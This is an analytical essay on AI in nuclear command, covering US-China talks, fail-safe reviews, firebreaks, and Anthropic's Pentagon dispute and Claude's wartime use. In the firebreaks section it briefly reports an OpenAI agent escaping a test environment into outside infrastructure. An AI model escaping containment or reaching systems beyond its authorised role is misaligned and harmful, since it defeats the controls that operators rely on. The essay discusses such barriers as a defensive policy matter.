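According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. This may do more to reduce nuclear risk than the AI dialogue, because a president warned of incoming missiles needs to be able to reach someone in Beijing, whatever software produced the warning.

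Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

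Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement because it applies to all major operations. But it is also weaker. Biden and Xi spoke of human control over the decision, while Bessent's version only calls for humans to be "involved", which would include an officer who approves a plan without reading it.

Meier wanted an agreement in order to slow the AI race, but nothing in these agreements would do that. Bessent said in the same interview that American AI companies must keep their technological lead. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

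### What Europe and NATO could do

Europeans have no seat at those talks. In their 2025 paper on China, Meier and Staack reject the idea that Europe should therefore wait for better times, calling it "dangerous, inadequate and lazy". They suggest in one sentence that China may be interested in discussing fail-safe reviews, based on a single article by Zhu Junwei, who has also written about how to translate the term into Chinese. Participants in a fail-safe workshop held in China with non-governmental partners agreed on a summary, which offers a little more support for the suggestion.

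A fail-safe review suits China better than most arms control proposals because it would not require Beijing to reveal any numbers. Beijing refuses even to acknowledge that it is building up its arsenal. Meier and Staack also want the P5 to tell other states about their talks on nuclear doctrine, for instance through the Stockholm Initiative, a disarmament group that Germany and Sweden started in 2019. According to Berghofer, the group called in 2025 for regular fail-safe reviews.

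Meier makes no AI proposal specific to NATO in his two texts on AI or in the 2025 paper, but his colleagues have made several. The European Leadership Network aims its fail-safe campaign at NATO as well as London, Paris and Moscow, and wants the alliance to conduct its own review. Bianco and Paul propose that NATO's advisory group on new technologies study the risks to NC3 and recommend guardrails to members. Berghofer wants the United States, Britain and France to brief their allies on how they review their safeguards, partly in classified sessions. She expects this to be easier than raising the subject under the NPT, because no adversaries would be present. Germany would have good reason to ask for such a briefing, since its air force trains to carry American nuclear bombs.

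### Firebreaks

The European Leadership Network (ELN) has since joined the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab in a project that starts from the same doubt Meier raised about the human in the loop. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funds it. The ELN's *Firebreaks* cites a 2024 statement by Congress that, whatever AI the armed forces adopt, carrying out the president's decisions must still require "positive human actions". This requirement applies only after the president has decided, so it offers no protection if a false report led to the decision. The partners call the human-in-the-loop policy necessary but insufficient. Kimball says the same, though his organisation is one of the partners.

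A firebreak in a command system would be a barrier that holds however the AI behaves. Kimball proposes automatic firebreaks that block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Gryazin wants several layers of them, so that an AI tool cannot reach data or functions outside its authorised role. He cites a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and got into outside infrastructure. He thinks this shows that assurances about how a model will behave are not enough, but does not think it proves that a language model could break into a nuclear command system.

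Barriers like these would turn Meier's general call for limits into measures that engineers can build and fail-safe reviewers can test. The partners plan to list specific measures and try them out in tabletop exercises on the American system. They will then ask specialists on other nuclear-armed states whether the measures would work there. The ELN will help mainly at this stage, which may be the hardest because outsiders know much less about Russian and Chinese command systems. A barrier inside one country's network also does little to reassure a rival that cannot know it is there.

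## Why Meier would not rely on AI companies

In his second text on AI, a June 2026 commentary for the European Leadership Network, Meier argues that AI companies will not help contain the dangers of their technology, so governments will have to impose rules on them. He bases this on one speech, given at the Vatican in May by Chris Olah of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Olah was replying to *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching) about AI.

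Meier found the encyclical, which is about 42,000 words long, surprisingly radical. Leo writes that private companies, often transnational, are the main force behind AI and have more resources than many governments. He holds the people who design and finance harmful systems morally responsible for them. He describes how the risk of nuclear war has grown, and warns that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible" and loosen human control over it. He offers three tests for military AI: a person must bear responsibility, ethical reflection must come before speed, and armed forces must have effective ways to identify and protect civilians. The second test bears most directly on nuclear command, where a leader may have ten minutes to decide.

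Leo urges governments to regulate AI and wants politics to be "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". He also speaks of disarming AI, by which he means rejecting the idea that technical power gives anyone the right to govern. Meier agrees with him on both points.

### Olah's speech and Meier's reading of it

In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) began by admitting that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed the need to make money, the need to stay at the front of research, geopolitics, pride and ambition. He said these pressures will always influence the laboratories, however sincere their staff are, so he wanted people outside to watch closely and criticise. He then asked for the Church's help with sharing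 AI's gains with the world's poor, working out how people can flourish alongside AI, and understanding what the models are.

Meier thinks Olah was evading responsibility. He wanted to hear how powerful companies could overcome these pressures, but heard Olah hand the job to others. When Olah said that nobody has a mechanism for sharing AI's benefits around the world, Meier called it a shrug. He objects most to Olah's silence about war. He wonders whether Olah kept quiet because Anthropic had supported the American war against Iran, or because it wanted the Pentagon's business back. He gives no evidence for either motive.

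Much of the criticism is fair. Olah promised nothing on Anthropic's behalf, and he did not mention war or nuclear weapons, although the encyclical covers both. Meier concedes that Olah had only seven minutes, but that does not fully explain what he left out, since he found time to describe states inside AI models that resemble joy and fear.

Meier's account of the rest of the speech is selective. He writes that Olah wanted the Church to pick up the pieces, but Olah closed by also appealing to scholars, civil society and governments, and he asked for critics who would tell the laboratories when they were failing. Meier also presents Olah's line that "these are not questions a lab can answer" as a reply to the Pope's warning about businesses that exploit human weakness. Olah was talking more broadly about what it would mean for people and families to flourish. He mentioned parents who worry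 about their children's minds, so Meier had some basis for the connection, but Olah never said that a company could not fix a harmful product.

Meier and Olah agree on more than Meier acknowledges. If commercial pressure always influences the laboratories, then someone outside them has to restrain them, which is Meier's conclusion. But Olah asked for criticism and dialogue, while Meier wants binding rules.

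### The comparison with the Manhattan Project

Meier thinks the speech could have been "an Oppenheimer moment". Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1946 he helped draft an American plan to put the most dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The plan failed, and in 1954 the US government withdrew his security clearance. Meier admits that the scientists did not prevent an arms race, but he admires them for trying and for accepting the consequences.

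Oppenheimer and his colleagues worked for a government and had no product to sell. Olah co-founded a company that needs customers and investors, so he would have more to lose by calling for strict limits on AI. This gives Meier a reason to distrust what company founders say about regulation.

But the history also counts against his remedy. After 1945 governments had complete control of the bomb, with no private company involved, and good advice from the people who had built it, yet they still raced to build more. AI would be even harder to control. Andrew Jones writes in another ELN commentary that states do not control AI and have no reliable tools for verifying what others do with it, which he finds a compelling objection to nuclear models of governance. He still thinks nuclear experts should adapt their methods to AI, and he notes that most proposals so far, including those from companies,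 are voluntary.

### A change of emphasis since 2024

Meier was less hostile to companies two years earlier. In his 2024 essay for the European Leadership Network, he saw it as an advantage for regulators that "a few big players" dominated the market. He added that these companies "have agency" and in some cases probably have more political influence than small states. He also quoted with approval a draft United Nations text that called for industry to help develop norms for military AI.

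This is mostly a change of emphasis. "Agency" means that companies can act, and Meier never said they would act well. He already complained that they spent only a fraction of their money on safety, and in both texts he looks to governments to set the rules. His view of market concentration has changed more. In 2026 he quotes the Pope's warning that power in a few hands tends to escape public oversight. Both views can be true. A regulator can inspect five companies more easily than five hundred, but each of the five will have more money and influence to resist regulation.

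### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Olah leads a research team and was speaking at a religious event, so his silence about war is weak evidence about Anthropic, let alone the whole industry. Meier's reasoning is a little better than a plain generalisation, because he argues that if even a company that presents itself as more responsible than its rivals will not accept responsibility, others will have to act. The way to test this argument is to look at what Anthropic did when a government wanted to use its models in war.

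Three months before the Vatican event, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He thought current models were too unreliable for such weapons, though he accepted that the United States might one day need them. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit any lawful use. According to Amodei, officials threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits.

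A nuclear attack was one of the examples the two sides argued about. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States. According to *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post report in the Philadelphia Inquirer, a defence official said Amodei had replied, in effect, that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to the use of Claude in missile defence. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* had reported the exchange first, but with hypersonic missiles. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Michael later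 said the dispute followed a debate about Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system.

At the end of February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and in March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic sued, and the courts split. In August a federal judge in California found that the designation under one law was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority was concerned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The judges also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude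 to prevent it from doing work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court probably would.

So at least one company was willing to lose government business over human control of weapons. Meier mentions this but overstates the Pentagon's demand when he writes that it wanted Anthropic to give up "all principles regarding human control in warfare". The dispute was about two specific limits, neither of which would prevent what he fears in nuclear command. A model used to assess a missile warning and recommend retaliation is not a fully autonomous weapon, because the president still decides. Amodei lists intelligence analysis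 and operational planning among the uses Anthropic already supports.

### Claude in the Iran war

Meier also writes that Anthropic "actively supported the US war against Iran". *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model, Claude, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The strikes began hours after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon had built it so deeply into its systems that replacing it would take months.

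Claude was running inside Maven, a targeting system built by the data company Palantir. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, carried a Washington Post report that Maven helped the military choose and rank targets as it struck 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) stresses that Claude was only one part of this much larger system, so it is hard to say how much the model contributed.

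The phrase "actively supported" is therefore partly right. Anthropic did not choose the war or the targets, and the government was trying to get rid of its product when the bombing started. But Amodei had written that the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he offered to keep Claude available for as long as the armed forces needed it. A company with that policy will not stop its models from helping to find missile launchers.

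### Company work on nuclear safeguards

Anthropic has also worked with the US government on a different nuclear danger. It built a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, and the national laboratories. The classifier is a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the aim as distinguishing a scientist who asks about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in early tests. It used the classifier on real conversations with Claude and said it would share the method with other developers.

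This work is useful and addresses Meier's worry that AI could help newcomers build weapons, but it doesn't address how existing nuclear states use AI. It also depended on the government, because a private company does not know which technical details are dangerous. The cooperation extends beyond safeguards, since Anthropic has also rolled Claude out at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear warheads.

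### Governments as the source of the pressure

The main problem with Meier's conclusion is that governments already decide what goes into nuclear command. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that armed forces are buying AI to save money, time and staff, but do not feel those pressures in nuclear war-fighting. If that is right, company behaviour has little to do with the risk of nuclear war, and even a better speech than Olah's would not have changed that risk much.

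In the Pentagon dispute, the government punished the company for wanting limits. Meier ends his commentary with "Over to you, governments!" but does not consider that a government may demand fewer restrictions than a company does. The Pentagon did tell the Washington Post that a human would remain in the loop for every decision to use nuclear weapons. But as Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative replied in the same report, that leaves open how much AI will shape the human's decision.

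Meier partly answers this by calling on "particularly legislators" to act. A parliament can restrain a defence ministry that will not restrain itself, but so far lawmakers have mostly left the armed forces out of their rules on AI. Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. If France bought AI solely to interpret missile warnings for its nuclear forces, the Act would not apply. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence. The EU Act does require developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, including the risk of helping someone build a nuclear weapon, but this again addresses the spread of weapons rather than their use. Csernatoni (2024), in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, called the lack of a global framework for military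 AI a "perilous regulatory void" and wanted the EU to lead in filling it.

A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes restricts the Pentagon only as far as the law does. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are a departmental directive, which it can rewrite without Congress. Congress's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons does not cover the advice a president receives. Meier's proposal to treat AI "just like any other new technology" would therefore not be enough for nuclear command. Legislators would have to write rules specifically for the armed forces.

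### What supports Meier's distrust

The dispute is also better evidence for Meier's distrust than the speech, because it shows that one company's refusal cannot keep a capability from the military if another will sell it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but officials told the Washington Post that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI quickly made its own deal after Anthropic's collapsed, and that xAI agreed to put its model into classified systems.

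Refusing was also expensive for Anthropic, which says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business and hurt its reputation before a planned public share sale. Other companies and their investors will have noticed. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* that a bipartisan group of former officials warned that the appeals court's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". A law that applied to every supplier would remove much of this problem, since no company would lose business to a less careful rival. But companies cannot make such a law, and an American one would not bind Chinese developers.

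Still, "count the private sector out" goes too far. For a time the Pentagon depended heavily on Anthropic. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, describes defence leaders' alarm when they realised how hard it would be to lose access to Claude. That dependence gave the company some bargaining power. But it is also a good reason to keep commercial models out of nuclear command, because no government would want a supplier to be able to change or withdraw part of its warning system.

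Governments will also need the companies' knowledge. If a fail-safe review covered a warning tool built on a commercial model, the reviewers would need to know how the developer trained the model, where it failed in tests and what changed in the latest version. Much of that information exists only inside the company. A government could make disclosure a condition of the contract so that it would not have to rely on the company's goodwill.
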